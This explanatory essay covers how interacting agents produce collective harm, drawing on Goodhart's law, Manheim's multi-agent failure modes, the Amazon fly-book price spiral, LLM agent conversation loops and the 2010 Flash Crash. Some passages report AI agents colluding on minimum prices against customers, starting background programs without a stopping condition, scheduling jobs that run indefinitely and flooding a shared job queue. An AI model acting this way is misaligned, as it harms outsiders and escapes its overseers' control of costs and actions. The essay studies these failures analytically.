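# How interacting agents with sensible objectives produce collective harm

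## What it means for a harm to arise between agents

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but defeats its purpose. Most work on it concerns a single system with a single badly chosen objective. A related kind of failure requires several agents. An agent is any program, person or firm that observes its surroundings and repeatedly chooses actions to serve an objective. Even if each agent competently pursues an objective that looks reasonable on its own, together they can empty a fishery or crash a market. It is then harder to tell whether anyone has made a mistake than it is with a single system. The vocabulary for such failures comes partly from AI research and partly from economics.

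### One agent with a poor measure

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it, which is difficult, the arm learned to flip it over. This raised the bottom face a block's height off the table and earned the reward without stacking anything. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had listed around 60 such examples, which they attribute to how the designers specified the task rather than to a fault in the learning algorithm.

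The height of the bottom face was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. Designers use proxies because they can seldom measure what they care about. Under Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking the goal it stood for. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when policymakers start using it for control.

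*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the collapse can happen. Here G stands for the goal and M for the measure.

The regressional variant is the mildest, and nobody can avoid it. Suppose M is G plus random noise. Selecting for high M also selects for high noise, so the winners turn out worse than their scores. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidates are usually less exceptional in skill than in height. If G and the noise are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread, a candidate who scores 10 has an expected G of 5, so selection still helps, but less than the scores suggest.

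In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit, so measured wind speed stops predicting damage when the damage is worst. The causal variant comes from intervening in the system. A planner who uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills changes the wind by building them, and enough windmills in one place make the map wrong. The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, is the colonial government in India that paid a bounty for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them.

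How much harm follows depends on the size of the rare errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, in which the proxy M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. Among the top scores, a higher M then goes with a lower G, so pushing the proxy further does damage. The paper suggests that this strong form of the law may apply to almost any algorithm working in a complex environment that it modifies, and that tests before deployment tend to miss the problem because they miss nonlinear dynamics. Other agents reacting to the algorithm are an obvious source of such dynamics.

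### Externality, feedback loop, equilibrium

Describing several agents takes three more terms, which a noisy restaurant can illustrate. The guests at one table raise their voices a little to hear each other, without considering that the extra noise bothers the neighbouring tables. This disturbance is an externality, which is an effect of an action on others, good or bad, that the actor's objective doesn't include.

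The neighbours speak up too, which adds to the background noise at the first table, so its guests raise their voices again. This is a feedback loop, a chain of responses in which an action's effects return as input to later actions. Some feedback loops damp a disturbance, as a thermostat does, and others amplify it.

After half an hour everyone is close to shouting. If the guests at only one table lowered their voices, they would stop hearing each other. The room has reached an equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and here everyone would prefer a quiet room.

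### Goodhart's law with several agents

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extends the four variants to systems with more than one agent. Its motivating example is poker. Programs already played the two-player game at a superhuman level, but with more players the game becomes so large that a program has to work with a simplified version, which also simplifies the other players. A good model of an opponent has to include the opponent's model of the program, which includes the program's model of the opponent, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant explain why such models generally stay incomplete. An agent is smaller than the environment that contains it, so it cannot store an accurate copy of that environment. The shortfall gets worse if the environment contains other agents of similar size.

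Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one where an agent that could have done well in some circumstances behaves in a way that hurts its own outcome because of what other agents do. Manheim distinguishes five modes of such failure.

- Accidental steering happens when several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate and that defeats its goal.
- Coordination failure happens when agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible.
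- Adversarial misalignment happens when an opponent with a good model of its victim seeks out the situations that the victim's own model handles badly.
- Input spoofing and filtering happens when an opponent feeds the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence from it.
- Goal co-option happens when an opponent controls the computer or system that the victim depends on and alters its objective, its data or its output.

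An opponent causes the last three, which belong mostly to computer security. Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen without hostility. In *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, a post about the paper, Manheim calls these two worrying because they cause trouble even for agents that are trying to cooperate.

### Accidental steering and the threshold model

Manheim's clearest model of accidental steering has a number of agents, each controlling one variable. Agent i's metric is simply its own variable, and all the agents share a goal that depends on the sum:

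$$M_i = x_i \qquad G = \begin{cases} a + \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le T \\ a - \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i > T \end{cases}$$

Here a is a constant and T is a threshold below which increasing any x improves the goal, so x is a good proxy there. Above T, increasing any x makes the goal worse.

With five agents, T = 10 and every x at 2, the sum is exactly 10 and the goal is at its maximum, a + 10. If each agent then raises its x to 2.1, every metric rises by 5%, but the sum becomes 10.5 and the goal drops to a − 10.5. No agent can see the sum, so each has a record of steady improvement both before and after the goal collapses.

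The model also shows why testing agents one at a time does not help. If every x starts a little lower, at 1.9, the goal is a + 9.5. An engineer who raises one agent's x to 2.1 and leaves the other four alone finds that the goal improves to a + 9.7. Testing any of the other agents this way would show the same improvement, but making all five changes together brings the sum to 10.5 again. This is a system-level failure, meaning that it comes from the agents' combined behaviour and would not show in a test of any one of them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) draws the same conclusion about current AI agents, for which some risks are entirely absent when an agent runs alone.

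Manheim argues that agents fail to notice each other because an agent looking for gains tends to find them in variables that nobody else is working on yet, which are easier to move and yield larger gains. The agents therefore spread out over different parts of the system, and each sees only its own part. In the real-world example of fishing, several groups each fish their own region and watch their local stock, until the total catch across all regions is large enough that the population collapses and recovers only very slowly. Manheim also cites work on scientific practice, where researchers competing on the same metrics keep finding new ways to loosen statistical standards. The paper's simplest case of a runaway interaction is a pair of pricing programs that raised the price of an ordinary biology book on Amazon to tens of millions of dollars.

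The model is highly simplified. In real systems, the effect seldom changes sign at a single point, and the formula leaves out time and the agents' responses to each other. A more interesting limitation is that information would prevent the harm in the model. Five agents that share a goal, know T and can see the sum will stop at 10, and they have no reason to disagree about who contributes what.

A reader of Manheim's post pointed out that overfishing would still occur even if everyone knew precisely what it would do. A boat that holds back bears the whole loss from its restraint but gets only a small share of the benefit. On this view, coordination failures are large versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists have studied for decades. In the standard two-player version, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they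 had cooperated. Of the five modes, only accidental steering struck the reader as new.

Manheim agreed that the connections to existing work were extensive. The post's complaint about game theory is that its standard models assume fully rational agents who all know each other's objectives, conditions that no real agent meets. I think both are right about different cases, and the difference matters in practice.

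Showing agents the total may be enough if they fail because they cannot see it, but it will not be enough if each agent gains from taking more regardless of the total.

### Coordination failure and wasted effort

Manheim models coordination failure as a contest over a fixed resource. Each agent divides a limited budget between bidding for a share of the resource and using that share. An agent's share equals its bid divided by the sum of all bids, so a larger share for one agent means less for the others. Bidding is therefore zero-sum, whereas using the resource can benefit everybody.

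Manheim leaves the payoffs general, but a version with two agents is simple enough to work by hand. Each agent has a budget of 12, and its output is its share of the resource times the money it has left. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource, has 11 left and produces 5.5. If one bids 2 while the other bids 1, the higher bidder gets two-thirds, has 10 left and produces about 6.7, while the other's output drops to about 3.7. So the bids rise until both agents bid 4, where neither gains by changing its bid alone. Each still gets half the resource but now produces 4, more than a quarter less than when both bid 1.

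These two agents are selfish. In Manheim's version, each agent's goal counts what all of them achieve, so none of them wants the waste. It can still happen if they fail to foresee each other's bids or if they prefer different uses for the resource. In research funding, for example, every project may be worth doing, but researchers compete because the pool of money is fixed and they disagree about which science matters most. The time they spend writing grant applications is time taken from research, and Manheim adds that the effort can sometimes exceed the benefit. Even agents that share goals can find it hard to leave such a state, because they have to move together. Manheim cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom for the conditions under which groups do manage it. They have to anticipate or notice the conflict, and they need a reliable way to resolve it.

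### Harm to outsiders

Manheim defines harm from the point of view of an agent whose own goal suffers. This leaves out cases in which the agents do well and someone else is harmed. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports a pricing game in which three to eight of its models competed as sellers, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. No seller's goal suffered, but in a real market the cost would have fallen on customers, who were not among the agents.

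In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) study risks that can affect a large part of a society, and they note that Manheim's paper does not evaluate effects on that scale. They also warn that good behaviour by each component does not guarantee good behaviour by the whole, which has to be judged against the purpose of the larger system. The following sections include cases of harm to the agents' own goals as well as harm to outsiders.

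### Three routes to collective harm

Those cases reach their bad outcomes by three routes, and a single case may involve more than one.

Mutual response is a feedback loop in which each agent's action is an input to the other's. This is how the restaurant gets loud. In correlated action, agents do the same thing at the same moment without reacting to each other, because they run on the same model, learned from the same data or follow the same signal. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game simultaneously, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name, which did no harm. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

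The third route is an inefficient equilibrium, in which each agent's behaviour is its best reply to the others', but some other combination of behaviours would leave everyone better off. The bidding contest is an example. The job queue is probably partly an example too, because once the other agents are asking for a slot 30 times a second, an agent that asks once a minute is unlikely to get one.

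We can distinguish the routes by which change would stop the harm. Delaying or capping the agents' reactions interrupts a mutual response but does little when identical agents all act on one signal. Making the agents more varied helps in that case. Neither change helps much with an inefficient equilibrium, because even slow, varied agents still have a reason to do the damaging thing. Stopping that harm requires changing the rules or the payoffs.

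Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, instead distinguish three failure modes based on the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on a convention of pulling over to the left, which they attribute to India. Either rule works well if everyone follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

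Conflict, in this usage, is any outcome among agents with partly differing goals that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could be better off without making another worse off. This includes exhausted fisheries as well as wars. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers who ought to compete keep prices high together.

Alongside these modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can contribute to failure largely regardless of the agents' objectives: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that only the group has), and multi-agent security. They consider Manheim's focus on over-optimisation helpful for some of these factors but too narrow to cover them all. The three routes correspond partly to the factors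 and partly to the modes.

| Route | What produces the harm | Closest match in Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual response | Agents react to each other's actions | Destabilising dynamics, a risk factor |
| Correlated action | Similar agents do the same thing at once | Network effects, a risk factor that includes reliance on the same models |
| Inefficient equilibrium | Each agent's best reply leaves the group or outsiders worse off | Conflict or collusion, both failure modes |

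Routes and failure modes match only loosely, because a route describes a mechanism and a failure mode describes a set of incentives. In Manheim's threshold model, the agents share a goal, so the failure mode is miscoordination, but the route is correlated action if all five raise x together. In collusion, high prices may suit the sellers, so the outcome counts as inefficient only when the buyers are included.

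Sorting by incentives is useful because it gives some idea of how more capable agents will change the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the objectives cause the trouble and greater capability may make the outcome worse. For example, five agents that share a goal and can talk have a decent chance of finding the threshold before they cross it, but two selfish bidders who get better at working out their best replies will only reach 4 each sooner.

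## Two pricing programs and a $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon drove the price of a new copy of a biology book above $23 million because each used a program that set its price based on the other's. This is about the simplest form of mutual response, and a reader can check each step with a pocket calculator.

### What happened to the price

The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a classic of developmental biology from 1992 that had gone out of print. The Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen told the story in a 2011 blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A researcher in his lab wanted an extra copy and found 15 used ones on Amazon, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. The new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, $2,198,177.95. Eisen first suspected a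 joke, but the sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses. One had received over 8,000 customer ratings in the past year and the other over 125,000.

The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million and less than $5,000 apart. By that evening the higher one had reached $3,536,675.57. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The higher price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. On 19 April profnath dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much.

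Somebody had evidently corrected the price, but it was climbing again. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April. The old multipliers would have raised bordeebook's price from $134.97 to about $171, then $217, then $275. None of these matches the price Anderson found, so one of the sellers may have changed something.

### Why a seller would want either rule

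Profnath's rule set its price 0.17% below the competition, which makes sense for a seller that has the book in stock and wants the lowest price on the page without giving up much money. Such rules were common. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a *Financial Times* report that third-party software let Amazon sellers stay, for example, $1 below their rivals at all times.

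Bordeebook's rule is stranger, since a seller who always charges 27% more than its competitor should expect few customers. Eisen considers the possibility that some buyers pay extra for a seller with a long record of good feedback, but finds this risky to rely on while the book sits unsold. He prefers the explanation that bordeebook did not own the book. It had seen profnath's listing, posted its own, and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. The markup would then cover the purchase and leave a profit. At the reset prices, bordeebook would have bought the book for $106.23 and sold it for $134.97.

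This is a conjecture that neither seller seems to have confirmed. After the price fell, Adweek reported that profnath no longer had the book in stock, while bordeebook still listed one copy. Bordeebook may have owned a copy all along, bought profnath's, or still been advertising a book it would have to find elsewhere, but the arithmetic is the same in each case.

### The loop gain

Write p for profnath's price, b for bordeebook's, and n for the number of completed rounds. In each round profnath moves first:

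$$p_{n+1} = 0.9983 \, b_n \qquad b_{n+1} = 1.270589 \, p_{n+1}$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$b_{n+1} = 1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times b_n \approx 1.2684 \, b_n$$

The factor 1.2684 is the loop gain, the amount by which one trip round the feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. Each round adds almost 27% to both prices, and after n rounds bordeebook's price is its starting price times 1.2684 to the power n. With the unrounded product, ten rounds multiply the price by 10.78. The rule reproduces Eisen's observations closely:

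| Round | Calculated higher price | Observed higher price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting point) | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds the calculation is off by $41, which is less than one might expect given that Eisen's multipliers are themselves rounded.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long the spiral went unnoticed. Starting from the reset price of $134.97, bordeebook would need 41 rounds to exceed its price on the day of discovery. If the original spiral began from a similar price and ran at one round a day, it had been going for about six weeks when Eisen's lab found it.

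When the product of the multipliers is below 1, the loop shrinks disturbances. Suppose one seller charges half its rival's price plus $20, and the rival charges 1.2 times the first seller's price. The gain is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the prices settle at $50 and $60. If the second seller lists its copy at $160 by mistake, $100 too high, the error shrinks to $60 after one round, $36 after two and about $22 after three. Without a fixed amount like the $20, a gain below 1 drives prices toward zero. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25%, both prices would have fallen by almost 5% a round, eventually to pennies.

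A gain of exactly 1 is the borderline case. If one seller always prices $1 below its rival, and the rival always prices $5 above that seller, both prices rise by $4 every round. They still never stop rising, but they would take more than five million rounds to reach $23 million.

### More than two sellers

Eisen remarks that even more bizarre things could happen with more sellers in the game. If they form a ring, with each one watching only the next, the gain is simply the product of all their multipliers. More generally, a seller may weigh several rivals at once. Let w(i,j) be the weight that seller i puts on seller j's price:

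$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij} \, p_j$$

If all the sellers repeatedly update their prices at the same time, the prices end up growing or shrinking by a common factor. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the table scales a set of prices whose proportions it leaves unchanged. For the two booksellers the largest eigenvalue is 1.126, the square root of 1.2684, because one simultaneous update covers only half of their loop.

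If a third seller joins and, like profnath, aims to price slightly below its competitors, each seller can base its price on the average of the other two. The two low-priced sellers multiply that average by 0.9983, and the remaining seller multiplies it by 1.270589. The factor then drops to 1.084, so prices still run away, but more slowly.

If sellers watch the cheapest rival instead of the average, two sellers that each charge 0.9983 times the lowest competing price will undercut one another, and both prices will drift down. Bordeebook's program would follow them down, staying 27% above. The spiral therefore needed a market with few sellers. Only two new copies were for sale, and both programs must have ignored the used ones at $35.54. Most books on Amazon probably avoided such spirals in part because these conditions weren't met.

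The growth factor can never exceed the largest total weight that any seller puts on its rivals, so if every seller's weights add up to less than 1, prices cannot grow without limit. Each seller can check this condition for its own rule without knowing anyone else's. But a reseller that has to buy the book before shipping it needs a multiplier above 1, so its rule fails the condition. Profnath's rule met the condition, but prices still spiraled because the other seller's rule did not.

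### Why a test would have passed both programs

Each pricing rule is stable on its own, because the prices keep rising only when the two programs react to each other. If the rival's price is fixed at $100, profnath's program charges $99.83, bordeebook's charges $127.06, and neither changes its price again. Testing a program against last year's prices would miss the problem too. Both tests would show the program doing exactly what its owner wanted, because neither fixed nor recorded prices react to the program being tested.

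If either rule deserves more suspicion, it is bordeebook's. It is stable only against a rival whose multiplier is below 1 ÷ 1.270589, or about 0.787. That rival would have to undercut by more than 21%, and no seller who just wants to be the cheapest has a reason to do that. Testing the program against a second copy of itself would have exposed the problem immediately, with a gain of 1.61, whereas prices set by two copies of profnath's program would have drifted gently downwards. But against a human seller who picks a price and leaves it alone, which may well be the situation its owner had in mind, bordeebook's rule is ordinary cost-plus pricing.

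Manheim rightly classifies the case as accidental steering. Being slightly cheaper than the competition is a decent proxy for making a sale as long as the competition charges something a customer might pay. Both programs kept hitting their targets to several significant digits long after prices had risen beyond that point.

### What a price ceiling would have changed

The obvious objection is that this was just a programming oversight. Eisen notes that the programs had no built-in sanity check on their prices. One line of code setting a maximum price would have fixed the problem.

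A price ceiling in either program would have prevented absurd prices in both. If bordeebook's price were capped at $500, profnath's would never go above $499.15. If only profnath's price were capped at $500, bordeebook's would stop at about $635.

But the ceiling leaves the gain at 1.2684. From the reset price of $134.97, bordeebook's price would reach a $500 limit in six rounds, less than a week at the observed pace, and stay there. If buyers would pay $120 for a new copy, neither seller would make a sale, just as at $23 million, and the error could last for years because a $500 textbook is unlikely to prompt a biologist to write a blog post. A more effective ceiling has to be close to what the book is worth, and a seller with a very large catalogue uses a program to avoid working that out for each title.

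If Eisen's conjecture is right, bordeebook would also gain little from a sale at the limit, because it would have to pay $499.15 for a book it was selling for $500. It would do better to withdraw the listing and alert a person, much as a stock exchange halts trading after a sharp move. A price floor is needed too, because a maximum doesn't stop buyers from manipulating prices downward. Manheim cites two readers of Eisen's post who suggested that buyers could exploit pricing rules like these programs' to get discounts. For example, a buyer might list a nonexistent copy for $5, wait for profnath's program to go to $4.99, and order the real one.

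Ceilings also have little to offer where pricing programs settle on prices that are high but stable and quite believable.

### Conversations that keep themselves going

Agents built on language models can form a similar loop, in which each message prompts the next. Whether the loop amplifies anything depends on what you measure.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several such agents email accounts, permanent storage and access to the chat service Discord, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. The team became interested in loops after a false alarm. Some agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them writing.

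The team then tried to produce a loop on purpose. A researcher asked an agent named Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. When asked to keep writing the time of its last check into the file it was watching, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. A chat between Ash and another agent, Flux, ended on its own after six minutes, although Flux had mistaken its own messages for those of another copy of itself.

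The fourth attempt worked. A researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They also designed a coordination protocol, and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

Sixty thousand tokens is roughly 45,000 English words, which is not much for nine days. The loop continued without growing because the researcher's instruction fixed the gain in messages at exactly 1, with each message producing one reply. If a third agent had been given the same instruction, and each agent had answered every message from the other two, one message would have brought two replies, those would have brought four, and the tenth round alone would have had 1,024. If each agent instead had a 10% chance of not replying,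 the average conversation would end after ten messages.

The bill can grow even when the rate of messages doesn't, because a model normally rereads the conversation before each reply. A hundred 200-token messages total only 20,000 tokens, but the model rereads about a million tokens unless the software trims or stores the history. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops" of this kind in sales talks, where an agent keeps rewording an approach that was already rejected. The proposed remedy includes a detector that responds to deadlocked exchanges by clearing the agents' copy of the conversation and sending a ready-made message.

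Published software occasionally lacks limits too. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and flagged 74 possible endless loops, nearly all of which could run up charges or tie up the model. Some involve only one agent, such as a planner that keeps requesting plans from the model until it gets a usable one.

Interacting agents can also amplify the content of a conversation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on tests of the model, describes conversations between two copies that were free to discuss anything. In at least 90% of these, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They moved on to profuse thanks, and by the thirtieth turn most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript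 contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Nobody had trained the model to do this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* likens it to a game of Chinese whispers with AI-generated pictures, which tends to end in caricature. On that view, a slight leaning in each reply is enough, because the other copy shares it and builds on it.

Unlike the book price, which can keep multiplying, this drift stops growing once the conversation has shrunk to emoji, and then it persists. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) gives examples of other models settling into different patterns. Nvidia's Nemotron ended up repeating slogans, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano settled on a template for paraphrasing. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 conversations between two models became repetitive within 25 turns, with each model echoing the other's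 last message.

These are laboratory conversations with no task, but something similar happened in a working business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) had one Claude agent run a small office shop and another act as its chief executive, setting targets and receiving reports. Both instructions are ordinary for a company, yet staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". One message listed a duration of 12 hours 47 minutes and results of $527 plus an "infinite pipeline". The cost of those nights is not on record. Firmer prompting eventually curbed the habit.

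*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the ecstatic endings disappeared with the 4.5 generation of models. Newer models still have trouble stopping, however. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations with itself, the two copies ended in a coherent, circular discussion of being unable to end. They were partly right, because the experiment ran for 30 turns whatever they wrote.

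Developers often handle this by limiting the number of rounds, which works like a price ceiling. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that many systems stop after a fixed number, such as four. This limits the computation, but it can cut off a useful discussion or accept an agreement that the agents would have reversed in round five. Letting the agents leave changes the gain itself. When Anthropic gave the two copies of Claude Opus 4 the option to end their conversation, they typically ended it after about seven turns, before the Sanskrit and the silence. Ash and Flux could not leave, because every reply had to contain another question.

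## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Programs on a financial exchange can react to each other within milliseconds, whereas the bookselling programs took a day to complete each round of their feedback loop. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6% in about four and a half minutes, without any news to explain it, and recovered most of the loss in the next 15 minutes. The Flash Crash involved thousands of traders with different objectives, and researchers still disagree about which of them mattered most.

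### Who was trading

The crash started in the futures market. A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a later date, at a price they agree on now. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall in prices can hedge by selling E-minis and keeping the shares. If prices fall, the gain on the futures will offset the loss on the shares.

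Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers buy from whoever wants to sell now and sell to whoever wants to buy now, for a small margin. A price move could wipe out that margin, so they hold few contracts and get rid of any excess quickly. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often and within milliseconds. Much of their trading resembles market making, though some of their profit comes from reacting faster than everyone else. All these participants trade through an order book, the exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell.

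### From 2:32 to 3:08

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the main official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's findings at length. Times here are Eastern.

Prices were already swinging widely that afternoon, and the order book held fewer offers than usual. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The report did not name the company, but according to CNNMoney (2010) the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. No trader had changed its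 E-mini position by as much in a single day that year.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs did too, buying E-minis when these became slightly cheaper than the shares in the index and selling the shares. Their trades spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

The fast traders did not want to keep their contracts either, so they passed them on, often to each other. According to the staff report, as quoted by the brokerage firm Themis Trading, they traded 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, a third of all trading in those minutes. Yet they never held more than about 4,000 at any point that day.

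By 2:45:28, offers to buy in the order book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

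The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, for example, went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within about four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). By 3:08 the E-mini was close to its earlier price, and most shares had recovered too.

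### How the volume rule closed a loop

The volume in the nine per cent rule included the program's own sales and any reselling that those sales set off. More selling therefore raised the target for the next minute, which made the rule less cautious than it sounds.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let V0 be the number of contracts that others would trade each minute without the program. Suppose each contract the program sells generates m contracts of total trading, counting the first sale. With m = 1 the buyer keeps the contract, and with m = 10 it changes hands ten times before someone keeps it. If the program sells S contracts a minute, total volume is V0 + mS, and the rule sets S at 9% of that:

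$$S = 0.09\,(V_0 + mS) \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = \frac{0.09\,V_0}{1 - 0.09m}$$

The loop gain is 0.09m. With V0 at 20,000 contracts a minute, the steady selling rates are:

| m | Loop gain | Selling rate | Contracts sold per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 × V0 | 1,978 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.164 × V0 | 3,273 | 23 minutes |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.9 × V0 | 18,000 | 4 minutes |

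Doubling m from 5 to 10 multiplies the selling rate by 5.5. The gain reaches 1 just above m = 11, and the selling rate would then grow without limit. In all three rows the program sells exactly 9% of the volume, so an owner checking whether it had followed its instructions would find nothing wrong.

In the real market, m would change from minute to minute. The selling rate would also take time to build, because the rule uses data from the previous minute. With m = 10, the rate would still be at only 65% of its final level after ten minutes.

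On the three previous days, traders exchanged an average of about 5,900 E-minis a minute. At that pace, selling under the 9% rule would have averaged 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes. On 6 May it took about twenty minutes. Themis Trading blamed high-frequency traders, arguing that their hot-potato volume had sped up the selling and that the order itself was not the problem. It estimated that traders exchanged 424,000 contracts in the four minutes from 2:41, about 18 times the usual pace.

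These figures don't show how much of that volume came from the loop, because nervous traders trade heavily anyway. The loop may also have been weaker than the table suggests when prices were falling fastest. In its reply to the staff report, CME Group (2010), the exchange's parent company, stated that the seller made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. With m = 10, a 5% share means a gain of 0.5, well below 0.9. The delay in the rule could explain the low share, because if volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's.

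The price fell because of a second loop, in which buyers withdrew as the price dropped, so the next sale pushed it down further. The volume loop determined only how fast the program sold, and a seller can sell quickly without moving the price if there are enough buyers.

### Did the fast traders change their behaviour?

Kirilenko and colleagues, who had all worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, used the agency's confidential records to study the crash. The records identify the buyer's and seller's accounts in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and cover over 15,000 accounts.

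They first classified the accounts, using only the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, so a trader's behavior during the crash could not affect whether it counted as one. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days. Its position at the close had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its holdings had to stay near that closing position from minute to minute. They called the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. About 189 Market Makers were active on a typical day. Most of the other accounts belonged to small traders, investors who were clearly buying or selling for the longer term, or "Opportunistic Traders", a mixed group that includes arbitrageurs.

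The 16 accounts made up 34% of trading on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

A second-by-second comparison of each group's holdings with the price shows that on ordinary days the Market Makers bought as the price fell and sold as it rose, which cushions price movements. The High Frequency Traders did the opposite over the same very short intervals. During the crash, the Market Makers' pattern changed, but the High Frequency Traders' pattern did not change detectably while the price was falling.

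The fast traders may have been following their usual strategies in a market where those strategies had become harmful. On ordinary days they made 34% of the sales that accepted an existing offer to buy, but 55% of the last hundred such sales before a price drop. They specialised in taking the last good offers before the price moved, which is profitable and fairly harmless when new offers keep arriving but empties a thin order book sooner.

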